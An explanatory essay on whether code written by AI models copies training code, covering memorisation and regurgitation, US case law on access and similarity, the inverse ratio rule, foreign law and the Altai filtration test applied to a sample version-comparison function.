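# Access, similarity and independent creation as a test for copied code in AI output

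## What would it mean for a code model to copy?

A code model is a large language model that writes computer programs. A programmer types a request, or the opening lines of a file, and the model writes the code that should follow. GitHub Copilot, a subscription service that GitHub and OpenAI developed, is one of the best known. Developers train these models on very large collections of other people's code, and occasionally a model's output contains part of someone's program, word for word or nearly so.

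Whoever wrote that program may then have a copyright claim, but only if the model's output came from their code and did not match it by coincidence. Courts have long faced this problem with songs and books. They seldom have direct proof of copying, so they usually infer it from the defendant's access to the earlier work together with similarities that chance would not explain. Applying that inference to a model requires some idea of how a model could copy.

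### Training, tokens and memorised passages

Language models work on tokens, which are numbers that stand for words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. In source code a token might be a keyword such as `return`, half of a variable name, or a bracket. The model itself is a large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers in it, called weights, which start out random. The U.S. Copyright Office, in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025), describes how developers set them. They feed the model a passage, have it predict each token from the ones before, compare the prediction with the token that really comes next, and nudge the weights so that the right token becomes slightly more probable. Then they repeat this over a vast number of passages. For Copilot, according to the programmers who sued in the Ninth Circuit's *Doe v. GitHub, Inc.* (2026), a federal appeals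 case from California, those passages came from billions of lines of public code, including every available public repository on GitHub. (A repository is the online folder that holds a project's files.)

Generating an answer uses the same prediction step. *The Files Are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) represents the model as a function $f_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for the weights. The function takes the tokens so far and returns a probability for every token in the vocabulary. A separate sampling procedure, $g_\varphi$, then picks one token. The program appends that token to the text and repeats both steps, so producing $k$ tokens from a prompt $z$ means applying the pair $k$ times: $(g_\varphi \circ f_\theta)^k(z)$. If the sampler always takes the most probable token, the same prompt always gives the same code. Most samplers choose partly at random, so the same prompt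 can give different code on different tries.

The probability that a particular passage $x_1 \dots x_n$ comes out whole is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$P(x_1 \dots x_n \mid z) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(x_i \mid z, x_1 \dots x_{i-1})$$

This product shrinks very fast. If a model gives each correct next token in a 300-token function a 90% chance, it will reproduce the whole function about twice in 100 trillion attempts. At 99%, it will do so about once in twenty attempts. A long exact match is therefore realistic only where the model is close to certain at almost every token.

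A model can assign such a high probability to a continuation for two reasons. The continuation may be conventional, since there are few sensible ways to finish a standard loop and any competent model will predict one of them. Or the model may have seen that very passage in training. Giorgio Franceschelli and colleagues, whose work the U.S. Copyright Office cites, tested Meta's Llama 3 on Noam Chomsky's deliberately meaningless sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously". After "Colorless", the model gave "green" a probability of 20%, and it gave each later word more than 90%. General knowledge of English doesn't make "ideas" likely after "colorless green", so the model has learned that particular sentence.

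For Cooper and Grimmelmann, a model has *memorised* a specific piece of training data when someone could reconstruct from the model, by any means, an exact or near-exact copy of a substantial portion of it. *Regurgitation* happens when the model outputs such a copy, whether or not the user intended it. *Extraction* is regurgitation that a user deliberately prompts. By these definitions, memorisation happens during training, and regurgitation only reveals it. A model can contain a memorised passage for years without anyone finding a prompt that produces it, and that prompt need not have any visible connection with the passage. In an experiment that Cooper and Grimmelmann recount, Milad Nasr and colleagues asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. After a while it began to output other text instead, including a near-exact copy of a published biography of the novelist Holly Black.

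When a model repeats text that the user supplied, the repetition is not evidence that the text is in the model's weights. Cooper and Grimmelmann asked ChatGPT to repeat the opening monologue of *Star Trek*, and then a parody about spices and a diner that they had just made up. It repeated both equally well. The *Star Trek* text may well be in the weights, but the model could have repeated it from the prompt alone, as it did with the parody.

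How much a model memorises varies widely. The factors listed by the U.S. Copyright Office include the number of weights, duplicates in the training data, repeated training on the same example, and how unusual the example is. Duplication makes popular open-source code a likely candidate for memorisation, since projects constantly paste it into one another. Meta pointed the Office to a study that put the memorisation rate of one model, GPT-J, at about 1%. The Office noted that GPT-J had trained on more than 200 million documents, so even 1% might not be trivial. GPT-J is also small and old by current standards, so the figure is weak evidence about the models people now use for programming.

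### Three places for a copy

People who argue about whether "the model copied" often have different copies in mind. US law defines a copy as an object from which a person can perceive, reproduce or otherwise communicate the work, with the help of a machine if necessary. Three things could meet that definition.

Developers make the first copies before there is a trained model. They download the code, convert and filter it, move it to fast storage and load it in batches during training. Most of those who wrote to the U.S. Copyright Office accepted, or at least did not dispute, that collecting and preparing data this way involves the author's right of reproduction. The disagreement is about whether fair use, the US doctrine that permits some unlicensed copying, excuses it.

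Whether the finished weights contain a copy is more contentious. Google told the Office that the model contains no copy of the training data, and OpenAI described weights as large strings of numbers that reflect statistical relationships. Cooper and Grimmelmann accept that models learn patterns but point out that a pattern can be specific enough to be the training passage itself. If a model prints a long distinctive passage that nobody put in the prompt, the information must have come from the weights. The Office found this argument persuasive for passages that a given model can reproduce. The argument seems right about where the information is stored, but it does not settle whether a court should treat the weights as infringing.

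The third copy is in the output, the code that appears on the user's screen and may end up in the user's product. The test of access and similarity applies to this copy. The other two matter to the test mainly as evidence. A training copy is one way for a model to have had access to a work, and the work could pass from there into the output through the weights. But a court could hold that a developer's training copies were fair use and still find that a particular output infringes.

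### What counts as copying a program

Copyright covers the way an author expresses an idea, but not the idea itself. The Free Software Foundation Europe (FSFE), in *Copyrightability of LLM-generated code* (2026), illustrates this with *The Lion King*, a film that has an owner even though nobody can own the idea of lions loosely performing *Hamlet*. In programs, the distinction is between expression and function. The US Copyright Act excludes any procedure, process, system or method of operation from protection, however original it may be. Suppose a function decides which of two software version numbers is newer, correctly ranking 2.10 above 2.9. Anyone may write a function that does this, and may use the same method of splitting each number at the dots and comparing the parts in turn. The first author may be able to protect the particular text, so far as the task left room for choice in how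 to break the work into steps, what to name things and what to write in the comments.

A plaintiff must prove ownership of the copyright, factual copying and improper appropriation. Factual copying means that the later work was made from the earlier one, directly or through another copy. Improper appropriation means that the copier took enough protected expression to infringe. In *Skidmore v. Led Zeppelin* (2020), an enlarged panel of the Ninth Circuit complained that lawyers too often use the phrase "substantial similarity" for both kinds of copying question. The case shows why the two should be kept separate. The jury found that two members of the band had access to the song "Taurus" before they created "Stairway to Heaven". It also found that the original elements of "Taurus" were not similar to the later song under the court's test, so the band won.

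An infringement claim over regurgitated code can fail in the same way. Cooper and Grimmelmann say that regurgitation is copying but need not be infringement. A model might regurgitate an alphabetical list of the fifty US states, which has no copyright to infringe, or a work in the public domain, or a fragment too small to matter. The copying might also be licensed or have a fair use defence.

Without factual copying there is no infringement, however close the match. In *Feist Publications, Inc. v. Rural Telephone Service Co., Inc.* (1991), a case about telephone directories, the US Supreme Court imagines two poets who compose identical poems without knowing of each other. Neither poem is unique, but both are original, so each poet has a copyright. Originality in copyright law means that the author did not copy the work and that it has some minimal creativity. The same goes for two programmers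 who independently write the same function. (In patent law, by contrast, someone who independently arrives at a patented invention can still infringe the patent.) The history of a piece of code therefore matters as much as its text, and a poet or programmer can at least be questioned about that history under oath.

### Open-source and copyleft licences

Putting code on the internet for free does not give up the copyright in it. Copyright arises automatically when the programmer writes the code, and the FSFE explains that sharing software is therefore illegal unless the owner grants a licence. Open-source licences let everyone use and modify the code, on conditions. The Ninth Circuit names attribution as one of the most common conditions. It requires anyone who passes on the code or something derived from it to include the licence, with the author's name and copyright notice.

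Copyleft licences, such as the GNU General Public License, also require anyone who distributes a work derived from the code to offer that work under the same terms. A company that wants to keep its source code secret will usually keep copyleft code out of it.

All of this depends on the notice staying with the code. The plaintiffs in *Doe v. GitHub* gave examples of what they alleged was Copilot reproducing their code "essentially verbatim" without the notices and licence terms. The appeals court ruled only on a claim about the missing notices, not on whether the output infringed copyright. A notice could be lost because it is often at the top of a file, or in a separate file, while the user wants a function from the middle. The U.S. Copyright Office also observes that developers sometimes strip the names of authors and owners from training text when they clean it. A user who gets only the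 function has no way to see that it came with conditions, and can infringe without knowing it, because innocence is generally not a defence to infringement in US law.

### A thirty-line function

Suppose a repository under a copyleft licence contains a 30-line function for comparing version numbers. A user who has never seen the repository asks a coding assistant for a function that does this. The assistant's answer matches the repository's function word for word, except that one variable is renamed and one comment is missing, and it includes no licence notice. A year later, the repository's author finds the code in the user's product and wants to know where it came from. There are four possible explanations.

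1. *The model memorised the function from that repository.* The author's own files were in the training data, and the model regurgitated them. This is factual copying in its simplest form.

2. *The model memorised it from someone else's copy.* Another project had pasted the function in, perhaps with the notice and perhaps without, and that project was in the training data. It is still factual copying, through an intermediate copy. But a developer who proves that the author's repository was never in the training set has not ruled it out.

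3. *The model read the function while working.* Many systems fetch material as they answer, by searching the web or a database and adding the results to the prompt, a technique known as retrieval-augmented generation. A coding assistant may also open files on the user's own machine, including third-party libraries that the user has installed but never looked at. Here the model need not have memorised anything, any more than ChatGPT needed to have memorised the parody about spices. The output is a copy all the same, and no inspection of the training data would reveal its source.

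4. *The model wrote it afresh because the task leaves few choices.* There are only so many sensible ways to compare version numbers, and the model arrived at one that the repository's author had also chosen. If so, there was no factual copying. Much of what the two versions share may also be function that nobody can own.

More than one explanation can apply to the same function. Within the same 30 lines, a model might write the splitting and comparing from general competence and reproduce a peculiar error message from memory. The last explanation applies less clearly to a model than to a human stranger, because the model may have trained on the original function and still have been able to write the same code without it.

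## How do courts infer copying from access and similarity?

The test that US courts use goes back to Judge Jerome Frank's opinion in *Arnstein v. Porter* (1946). Ira Arnstein, a songwriter, accused Cole Porter of plagiarising his tunes. The trial judge called Arnstein's story "fantastic" and ended the case without a trial. Frank, writing for the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, thought a jury should hear the case.

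### The two questions in *Arnstein*

Frank asked first whether Porter had copied from Arnstein at all, and then whether he had taken so much that the copying was improper. Unless the defendant admits factual copying, a jury has to infer it from access and similarity. Frank allowed strong evidence of one to make up for weaker evidence of the other, within limits. If two works have nothing in common, no amount of access proves copying. If there is evidence of access and some similarity, the jury decides whether the similarity is enough. If there is no evidence of access, the similarities have to be so striking that the composers could not have arrived at them independently.

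Arnstein's case fell in the middle. The appeal judges listened to recordings and heard similarities, but not enough to support an inference of copying without evidence of access. Even Frank found part of that evidence, a story about "stooges", hard to believe. But one of Arnstein's songs had sold more than a million copies, and others had gone to radio stations and band leaders. A jury that disbelieved Porter's denials could infer from this that he had come across the music. Arnstein lost at trial and again on appeal, in the Second Circuit's second *Arnstein v. Porter* decision in December 1946. Courts still ask the two questions, but Mark Lemley (2024), in *How Generative AI Turns Copyright Upside Down*, doubts that Frank's reluctance to end such a case before trial would survive today.

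Factual copying and improper appropriation call for different evidence. In Arnstein v. Porter, Judge Frank allowed experts to dissect and compare the works on the question of factual copying. For improper appropriation, he wanted the reaction of ordinary listeners, because copyright protects the money a songwriter can earn from them. He considered the views of trained musicians irrelevant to this question. According to GW Law's commentary on the case, Judge Clark, who dissented, thought this was backwards and that experts should help the court work out which parts of a song are protectable.

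### Two kinds of similarity

Lawyers confuse factual copying with infringement because similarity is relevant to both. *Probative* similarity is evidence of factual copying, while *substantial* similarity is likeness in protected expression great enough to infringe. Judge Kenneth Lee wrote in *Woodland v. Hill* (2025), a Ninth Circuit case about photographs, that the standard for probative similarity is much easier to meet because the similarities need not be extensive.

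Probative similarity can also include elements that copyright doesn't protect. In *Skidmore v. Led Zeppelin*, the Ninth Circuit confirmed that these elements count as evidence of copying, although the court must exclude them when it considers improper appropriation. In *Feist*, Rural had planted a few fictitious listings in its telephone directory to catch copiers, and four of them appeared in Feist's directory. This proved that Feist had copied, but Feist still won because the names and numbers it took were not protected. A misspelled comment in a program could likewise show where the code came from, even if the comment has no value as expression.

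If a defendant admits copying, the plaintiff does not need to prove it through similarities and only has to show that the defendant took too much.

In the trial over "Stairway to Heaven", the judge took care to keep evidence of access from affecting how the jury judged similarity. Skidmore, who sued on behalf of the trust that owned "Taurus", wanted to play recordings of the song while the jury watched the guitarist Jimmy Page listen. The recordings were relevant to access, but they contained embellishments missing from the one page of sheet music that the copyright covered. A jury that heard them might have compared the recordings, rather than the sheet music, with "Stairway". The judge had Skidmore's lawyer play them to Page with the jury out of the room, then question him about them once the jury returned. Page said he owned a copy of the album with "Taurus" on it but denied knowing the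 song.

### What counts as access

Page's answer was unusually helpful to the plaintiff. More often, the plaintiff has no direct evidence that the defendant saw or heard the work, and has to show that the defendant had a reasonable opportunity to do so. Lee gives the two usual ways to show this. One is a chain of events linking the work to the defendant, such as a manuscript sent to an editor who later worked with the defendant. The other is evidence that the work had spread so widely that the defendant could easily have come across it. Either way, the plaintiff has to show that access was reasonably possible, not merely possible.

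Judge Richard Cudahy's opinion in *Selle v. Gibb* (1984) gives an example of access that was only a bare possibility. Ronald Selle wrote a song called "Let It End" in 1975, played it two or three times around Chicago with his band, and sent a tape and sheet music to eleven music companies. Eight returned the material and three never replied. In 1978 he heard the Bee Gees' "How Deep Is Your Love" and thought he recognised his own tune. A jury found for him, but the trial judge set the verdict aside, and the Seventh Circuit, the appeals court that covers Chicago, upheld the judge's decision. One of the three silent companies could conceivably have passed the tape to the Bee Gees, but Selle had no evidence that any of them did, or that anybody connected with the group was in Chicago when he performed.

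Cudahy declined to say how many copies a plaintiff needs for wide dissemination. The earlier cases that he and Lee cite do not produce a clean line either:

| Work | How far it had spread | Enough evidence of access? |
|---|---|---|
| Song in *Cholvin v. B. & F. Music* (1958) | 200,000 records, 2,000 copies of sheet music, several national broadcasts | Yes |
| Home video in *Rice v. Fox* (2003) | 17,000 copies | No |
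| Song in *Jewel Music v. Leo Feist* (1945) | Almost 10,000 copies, national broadcasts | No |
| Novel in *Jason v. Fonda* (1981) | Fewer than 1,000 copies | No |
| "Let It End" | Two or three local performances, eleven companies | No |

These figures date from the era of records and videotapes. Anything on the internet is now available to billions of people, which might make access easy to prove. The Ninth Circuit suggested as much in *Skidmore*, where it remarked that a plaintiff might now establish access by a "trivial showing" that a work is available on demand. Lemley takes the remark at face value. He thinks access to published works is now close to universal, and that the theory that a work is "somewhere on the internet" has largely been enough. The Motion Picture Association read the remark much more narrowly in its 2021 amicus brief (an argument from someone outside the case) in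 *Gray v. Perry*. It argued that the court was only explaining what was wrong with a different rule, the inverse ratio rule, and did not intend to lower the standard for access.

*Woodland v. Hill* is much closer to the second reading. Rodney Woodland, a freelance artist and model, posted semi-naked photographs of himself on Instagram, where each of the posts at issue got between eight and seventy-five likes. Montero Lamar Hill, the recording artist Lil Nas X, later posted semi-naked photographs of himself, and Woodland sued, claiming that they copied his. Woodland conceded that his photographs had not spread widely, so he needed to show access through a chain of events linking them to Hill. He argued that because he and Hill posted similar material, Instagram's recommendation algorithm would have shown his posts to Hill.

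Lee agreed that platforms, unlike a lone website, push material at people who never searched for it, which can make access easier to prove. But Instagram has over a billion users, so both men's use of it raised only a bare possibility of access. The documents Woodland relied on described recommendations based on things like the accounts a user follows and the posts a user likes or comments on. Nothing in those documents indicated that posting similar photographs was enough, and Woodland did not allege that Hill had followed or liked anything connected with him. Lee summarized the earlier case law by writing that "availability should not be confused with access". Woodland also argued that so many similar photographs could hardly be an accident, but Lee held that the number of allegedly copied works does not prove access.

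The court upheld the dismissal. *Copyright's Big Year* (2026), by the law firm Debevoise, describes the ruling as a tighter standard for pleading access, but one that also hints at what future plaintiffs should look for, such as follows, likes and other traces of contact. It is less clear how far the ruling applies beyond people. Woodland had to explain how Hill would have come across twelve photographs among billions, whereas a company that downloads every public code repository has access to all of that code without an algorithm recommending it.

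Lemley also claims that essentially all modern cases assume access and are decided on similarity, which looks too strong even on evidence he cites. Clark Asay surveyed copyright opinions and found that, of those that decided the copying question, slightly over 52% did so on access alone, while only a little over 25% looked at similarity of any kind. Lemley's explanation is that many defendants do not dispute the similarity. That may be right, but the court still has to decide access in those cases.

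### When similarity is enough by itself

Frank's rule for striking similarity leaves open how resemblance can substitute for evidence that the defendant had access to the work.

In *Ty, Inc. v. GMA Accessories, Inc.* (1997), Judge Richard Posner of the Seventh Circuit explained how courts can infer access from similarity. Ty, the maker of Beanie Babies, had sued GMA over a bean-bag pig and cow that resembled its own. Posner reasoned that copying entails access, although access does not entail copying, since people buy many things they never copy. So if two works are so alike that the second is very probably a copy, its maker very probably had access to the first, and the plaintiff does not have to prove access separately.

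To support an inference of copying, the second work must resemble the first and also differ from other things that could explain the resemblance. Posner imagines two people who photograph Niagara Falls from the same spot, at the same time of day and year and in the same weather. Their pictures could be identical even if neither copied the other, because both copied the waterfall. "A similarity may be striking without being suspicious," he writes. Preston's similarity to Squealer was both striking and suspicious. Preston looked very little like a real pig, and GMA could not point to any other pig, real or fictional, that would account for the close resemblance.

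GMA answered with a sworn statement from Preston's designer that she had never looked at a Squealer before she submitted her drawing. Posner accepted this, but the finished toy resembled Squealer much more than the drawing did, and GMA offered no evidence about what happened between the drawing and manufacture. GMA's cow, Louie, was also so close to Ty's Daisy that GMA must have copied Daisy, and a company that had obtained one Beanie Baby could presumably obtain another. Rebecca Tushnet, in *Revisiting Ty v. GMA* (2024), has never been convinced that the pigs were substantially similar, and suspects that the cows influenced the court's view of them. Posner warned that his account of the facts was tentative because the case had not yet gone to trial, but his reasoning holds even if he was wrong about the pigs.

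It has to fit with *Selle*, which the same court had decided thirteen years earlier. Cudahy wrote there that similarity is only one piece of circumstantial evidence about access, and that a plaintiff must always have enough evidence to make access reasonably possible. Another appeals court and the leading treatise on copyright took this to mean that similarity alone is never enough. Posner rejected that reading because a sufficiently close similarity is itself evidence of access, which the defendant can rebut. This seems the better view, but Cudahy was right that there is a limit. If a composer kept a song locked away and nobody else ever heard it, a later song cannot be a copy of it, however similar they sound.

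*Selle* is more useful on what makes a similarity striking. Selle's only expert, the music professor Arrand Parsons, found that 24 of the 34 notes in the first eight bars of Selle's tune matched notes in the Bee Gees' tune in pitch and position, and that all 14 notes in the last four bars matched in pitch. He testified that the two songs could not have been written independently. Maurice Gibb, one of the Bee Gees, had also mistaken part of Selle's song for his own.

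None of this evidence was enough for Cudahy, because a count of matching notes did not show how unusual the matching parts were. Popular songs are short and repeat simple themes, yet Parsons had not compared these two with any others. The defendants had prepared a tape comparing them with extracts from a Beatles song, Beethoven's Fifth Symphony and earlier tunes by Barry Gibb, and there were at least superficial similarities among all of them. The Bee Gees could have been drawing on their own earlier songs, and Selle had not met his burden of showing that a common source was unlikely.

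According to Cudahy, better evidence would be an apparent error or unexpected departure from the usual pattern that appears in both works, or a particularly intricate matching passage. Even a difference can be suspicious if it looks like a crude attempt to disguise copying. In *Heim v. Universal Pictures Co.* (1946), the Second Circuit said that a single brief phrase could be enough to show copying, even with weak or no proof of access, if its treatment was too idiosyncratic to be a coincidence.

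### Copying without knowing it

A court can find copying even if the defendant doesn't remember the original or know that they copied it. The best-known case is Judge Richard Owen's decision in *Bright Tunes Music Corp. v. Harrisongs Music, Ltd.* (1976), about George Harrison's "My Sweet Lord" and an earlier hit, the Chiffons' "He's So Fine".

Both songs build on two short musical phrases. "He's So Fine" has the first phrase four times and then the second four times, with a grace note (a quick ornamental note) in the second of those repetitions. "My Sweet Lord" has the first phrase four times and the second three times, with the same grace note in the same place. The harmonies are identical. Neither phrase was new, but all the experts agreed the pattern was highly unusual, and Harrison's own expert admitted he had never come across it elsewhere. Charles Cronin, commenting on the case, compares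 the grace note to a copied mistake.

Access was easy to establish because "He's So Fine" had been number one in the United States for five weeks and a top hit in England for seven. On one date in 1963, it was number twelve in the English chart while a Beatles song was number one.

Harrison testified that he began "My Sweet Lord" after slipping away from a press conference in Copenhagen, when he played some chords and sang "Hallelujah" and "Hare Krishna" over them. The melody took shape later in a London studio with the singer Billy Preston, and Harrison could not say who had thought of the grace note. Owen believed that neither man was conscious of using the older song. He concluded that the combination had pleased Harrison because Harrison subconsciously knew it had already worked in a song he did not consciously remember, and he held that this was still infringement.

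A sincere denial therefore does not defeat the inference, since the person may not know where the tune came from. Lemley says that nobody can attribute similarity in AI output to subconscious copying by the AI, but his essay is mainly about whether one user copied another user's prompt. When a model outputs a long passage from its training data, the court does not have to suppose that the model has a subconscious. What mattered in *Bright Tunes* was that the later work came from the earlier one, and Owen did not require intent.

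### The inverse ratio rule

Under Frank's test, a jury can infer copying from less similarity when there is more access. The Ninth Circuit turned this into the inverse ratio rule, which it defined inconsistently for about forty years.

The rule began in 1977 with *Krofft*, a case about the McDonald's characters. The court said that a high degree of access justified a lower standard of proof for substantial similarity, but admitted that this was impossible to quantify. It also didn't say whether the rule applied to copying or to unlawful appropriation, Frank's two questions. The court backed away from the rule ten years later, then returned to it through the 1990s. In 2002 it allowed an inference of copying from a collection of generic similarities because the defendants had not disputed access. It did not say until 2018 that the rule could help to prove copying but not unlawful appropriation.

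Access is evidence of where the later work came from, but it has no bearing on whether the defendant took enough protected expression to infringe. A novelist who admits to having a rival's book open on the desk, but borrows only its basic idea, has taken no protected expression.

In *Skidmore* the full court dropped the rule altogether, on the grounds that it was not in the statute, defied logic and created uncertainty. The Second, Fifth, Seventh and Eleventh Circuits had already declined to adopt it, which left only the Sixth in favour. The judges also worried that if the internet gives almost everybody access to almost everything, the rule mostly lowers the amount of similarity that plaintiffs have to show, and helps popular works the most.

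*Proving Copying* (Balganesh and Menell, 2022) defends the rule as a way of judging circumstantial evidence of factual copying. Columbia Law School's *Faculty Insight* reports Balganesh's view that the court was wrong to dismiss a principle that other areas of law also use. In a later Ninth Circuit case, Woodland argued that the reverse of the rule still applied, so that his photographs' close similarity to Hill's reduced the access he had to prove. Lee noted that at least some of the reasons in *Skidmore* would also count against the reverse rule, but he left the question open because the photographs were not similar enough for it to matter. Rejecting the reverse rule completely would be odd, because striking similarity is the extreme case of it.

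### The probability of copying

Hiroaki Chiba-Okabe (2024), in *Probabilistic Analysis of Copyright Disputes and Generative AI Safety*, proves that a version of the inverse ratio rule has to hold if it is confined to factual copying. The proof needs four assumptions:

1. Nobody copies a work without access to it.
2. Given access, closer similarity never makes copying less likely.
3. Stronger evidence of access never makes access less likely, and neither does closer similarity.
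4. Evidence of access other than the similarity itself, such as sales figures, bears on copying only by way of whether there was access.

Write $C$ for copying, $A$ for access, $S$ for the degree of similarity and $E$ for the other evidence of access. Either there was access or there wasn't, so

$$P(C \mid S,E) = P(C \mid A,S,E)\,P(A \mid S,E) + P(C \mid \text{no } A,S,E)\,P(\text{no } A \mid S,E)$$

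By the first assumption, the second half of this is zero. By the fourth, $E$ makes no difference to copying once access is given, so it drops out of the first term. What remains is

$$P(C \mid S,E) = P(C \mid A,S) \times P(A \mid S,E)$$

The probability of copying is the probability of access given all the evidence, multiplied by the probability of copying given access and the observed similarity.

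In most civil cases the plaintiff has to show that a claim is more likely true than not, which people often read as a probability above 0.5. Suppose two songs are so alike that, if the defendant had access, the chance of copying is 0.9. But the evidence of access is thin, and even with the similarity taken into account the chance of access is only 0.5. The probability of copying is then 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and the plaintiff fails. If a witness then remembers the plaintiff's song playing at a party the defendant attended, and the chance of access rises to 0.7, the probability of copying becomes 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. The plaintiff has now proved copying, although the songs are no more alike than before.

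The trade-off between access and similarity follows directly. When the chance of access is 0.7, the first factor has to be above about 0.71 for the product to pass 0.5. When the chance of access is 0.95, the first factor only has to be above about 0.53, so weaker similarity can be enough. Chiba-Okabe's proof starts with the lowest degree of similarity that passes the threshold with weak evidence of access, then replaces that evidence with something stronger. The first factor stays the same and the second cannot fall, so the same similarity still passes. The required similarity therefore stays the same or goes down. Showing that it definitely goes down takes a further assumption about how large the steps are. The same argument, with the roles exchanged, shows that closer similarity never increases the evidence of access a plaintiff needs.

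Similarity affects both factors, because a very close match makes copying likely given access and also makes access itself more likely. This is Posner's point about striking similarity in another form. But the product of two factors can fall below 0.5 even when each is above it. If each is 0.6, the product is only 0.36. Chiba-Okabe makes this point against the suggestion that moderate evidence of access and moderate evidence of similarity can support each other. The result depends on how moderate the evidence is, since two factors of 0.75 give about 0.56.

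The proof does not show that *Skidmore* was wrongly decided. It does not support the version of the rule that lowered the standard for substantial similarity, and it does not supply the numbers a jury would need. Chiba-Okabe acknowledges that treating legal fact-finding as probability has long-standing critics. The fourth assumption is also doubtful in some cases. It treats access as something a person either had or didn't have, so once access is certain, further evidence of exposure doesn't change the formula's result. But someone who heard a song every day for a year is more likely to reproduce it than someone who heard it once. Similarly, duplication in training data makes memorisation more likely, so a model is more likely to reproduce a function that appeared there a thousand times than one that appeared once.

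The first factor is harder to estimate. It depends on how often someone who had access but did not copy would produce the same similarity. Parsons could not tell the court how often that would happen with "How Deep Is Your Love", because he had compared it with only one other song.

### The United Kingdom, China and Japan

Other legal systems also require some connection between the two works, though they divide up the proof differently.

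In the United Kingdom, the claimant must show that the defendant copied the whole work or a substantial part of it. The House of Lords explained the steps in *Designers Guild v Russell Williams* (2000), a case about fabric designs. The judge first asks whether the similarities are close, numerous or extensive enough to make copying more likely than coincidence. If they are, and the defendant had access to the earlier design, the defendant must satisfy the judge that the similarities did not result from copying. Whether the part taken is substantial depends on its importance to the claimant's work, even if the two designs as a whole look quite different.

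Chinese courts use a formula usually translated as "contact plus substantial similarity". Contact includes a reasonable opportunity to see the work, and courts often infer contact if the work had already been published. This standard is considerably easier for a plaintiff to meet than the one in *Woodland*. The defendant can answer with evidence of independent creation.

Japanese law requires reliance, meaning that the later author must have known the earlier work and used it. In a 1978 case about the song "One Rainy Night in Tokyo", the Supreme Court of Japan held that a person who creates the same thing without knowing of the earlier work does not infringe, even if the ignorance was careless. Defendants seldom admit to reliance, so courts usually infer it from the defendant's opportunity to see the earlier work and from how similar the two works are.

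## Which similarities between two programs point to copying?

Programmers have less freedom than songwriters. A program that sends email has to follow the rules that mail servers follow, use the commands its programming language provides, and run fast enough to be useful. Two people who have never met can therefore write email programs that have a lot in common. A court that treated every similarity as suspicious would often find copying where there was none.

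Judge Walker described these constraints in the Second Circuit's *Computer Associates International, Inc. v. Altai, Inc.* (1992), a dispute over programs that schedule jobs on IBM mainframes. A programmer works within limits set by the computer, the other programs the code has to work with, the manufacturer's standards, the customer's industry and the habits of the profession. Efficiency narrows the choice further, because a routine that could be written in many ways may have only one or two versions worth using. If two programs share an efficient structure, Walker wrote, independent creation may be as likely an explanation as copying.

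Similar behavior alone is even weaker evidence of copying. In *Edozo v Valos* (2026), an English court struck out a claim that a competitor had indirectly copied a program's source code by reproducing a sequence of steps in its user interface. Marks & Clerk's *Form vs function a new IPEC copyright ruling* recounts the judge's comparison with two puddings, which can look and taste identical even though neither chef infringed the copyright in the other's written recipe.

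### Filtering a short function

Walker's opinion is best known for a three-step test of whether one program takes protected expression from another: abstraction, filtration and comparison. He designed it for the structure of whole programs rather than their literal text, but a small function is enough to show how it works. This one, in the language Python, decides whether one version number is newer than another:

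```python
def is_newer(left, right):
    # pad the shorter verison with zeros
    spare = 17
    a = [int(p) for p in left.split(".")]
    b = [int(p) for p in right.split(".")]
    while len(a) < len(b):
        a.append(0)
    while len(b) < len(a):
        b.append(0)
    for x, y in zip(a, b):
        if x != y:
            return x > y
    return False
```

The code splits each version number at the dots, turns the pieces into integers, pads the shorter list with zeros, and compares the lists from left to right until it finds a difference. The line `spare = 17` does nothing, and the comment misspells "version".

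Abstraction means describing the plaintiff's program at several levels of generality. The lowest level is the individual instructions, the next is the four steps of splitting, converting, padding and comparing, and the highest is the program's purpose, to find the newer version. The trial court in *Altai* used five levels: the binary code the machine runs, the source code, the lists of information that parts of the program pass to each other, the services the program requests from the operating system, and the general outline.

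In the filtration step, the court goes through each level and removes whatever copyright does not protect. The purpose of `is_newer` is an idea, and so is the general method. Stopping at the first difference is the efficient choice, so it probably goes too under the merger doctrine, which denies protection when there is essentially only one way to express an idea, because protecting the expression would give someone a monopoly on the idea. The dots come from how people write version numbers, which is an external factor. Padding with zeros is a stock technique that anyone may use. The court might be left with the wording of the comment, the choice of names, and perhaps the decision to pad with two separate loops.

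The last step is to compare what remains with the defendant's program and ask how important any copied part is to the plaintiff's program as a whole. So little of `is_newer` remains that a second function could follow the same four steps in the same order without infringing.

In *Altai*, an employee had brought Computer Associates' code with him, and about 30% of Altai's first program came from it. Altai accepted liability for that version. The appeal was about a rewritten version, which had virtually no lines in common with the original. The Second Circuit held that the rewritten version did not infringe. It agreed with the trial judge that most of the remaining similarities came from the public domain or from what the programs had to do. The two programs requested similar services because they ran on the same operating systems, and their organisation charts were too simple and obvious to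 count.

Walker's one correction to the trial judge's method was that courts should filter the plaintiff's program instead of the defendant's, because the defendant may have added a lot of unrelated material that can make a small but vital piece of copied code look trivial.

### Useless details as evidence

Walker noted that factual copying is judged by comparing the two works in their entirety, so the details that filtration removes still count. If a stranger's function contained both the misspelt comment and the useless line from `is_newer`, they would be very hard to explain without copying. Splitting at the dots is no evidence of copying, because nearly everyone would do it.

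The weight of a shared detail depends on how much more often it appears in copies than in independent work:

$$\frac{P(\text{detail shared} \mid \text{copied})}{P(\text{detail shared} \mid \text{not copied})}$$

Suppose that 95% of copies split at the dots and 90% of independent functions do too. The split is then only about 1.06 times as likely in a copy, so it hardly helps either side. Now suppose that the misspelling "verison" survives in 80% of copies and appears in one in 10,000 independent functions. It is then 8,000 times as likely in a copy. These numbers are invented, but the gap between a real misspelling and a real design choice could easily be that large.

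The absence of a telling detail is much weaker evidence, because copiers can correct mistakes. On the same numbers, 20% of copies would lack the misspelling, and so would nearly all independent functions, so its absence favours independent creation by only about five to one.

*EF Johnson Co. v. Uniden Corp. of America* (1985), decided by the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, contains unusually many such details. E.F. Johnson made two-way radios for vehicles such as taxis and police cars, with software that let many users share a few channels. Uniden wanted to sell radios that worked with Johnson's system, and its engineers admitted extracting Johnson's program from the radios and studying it. Access was therefore not in doubt, and the argument was about similarity.

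Both programs contained the pattern 1011000, but this does not point to copying, because every compatible radio needed the pattern to recognise other radios' signals. Uniden also needed a table of ones and zeros to detect transmission errors. It could have arranged this table in any of 32 ways, but it used Johnson's arrangement. If every arrangement were equally likely, the two would match by chance about 3% of the time. The true figure could be higher, because engineers may find some arrangements more natural than others.

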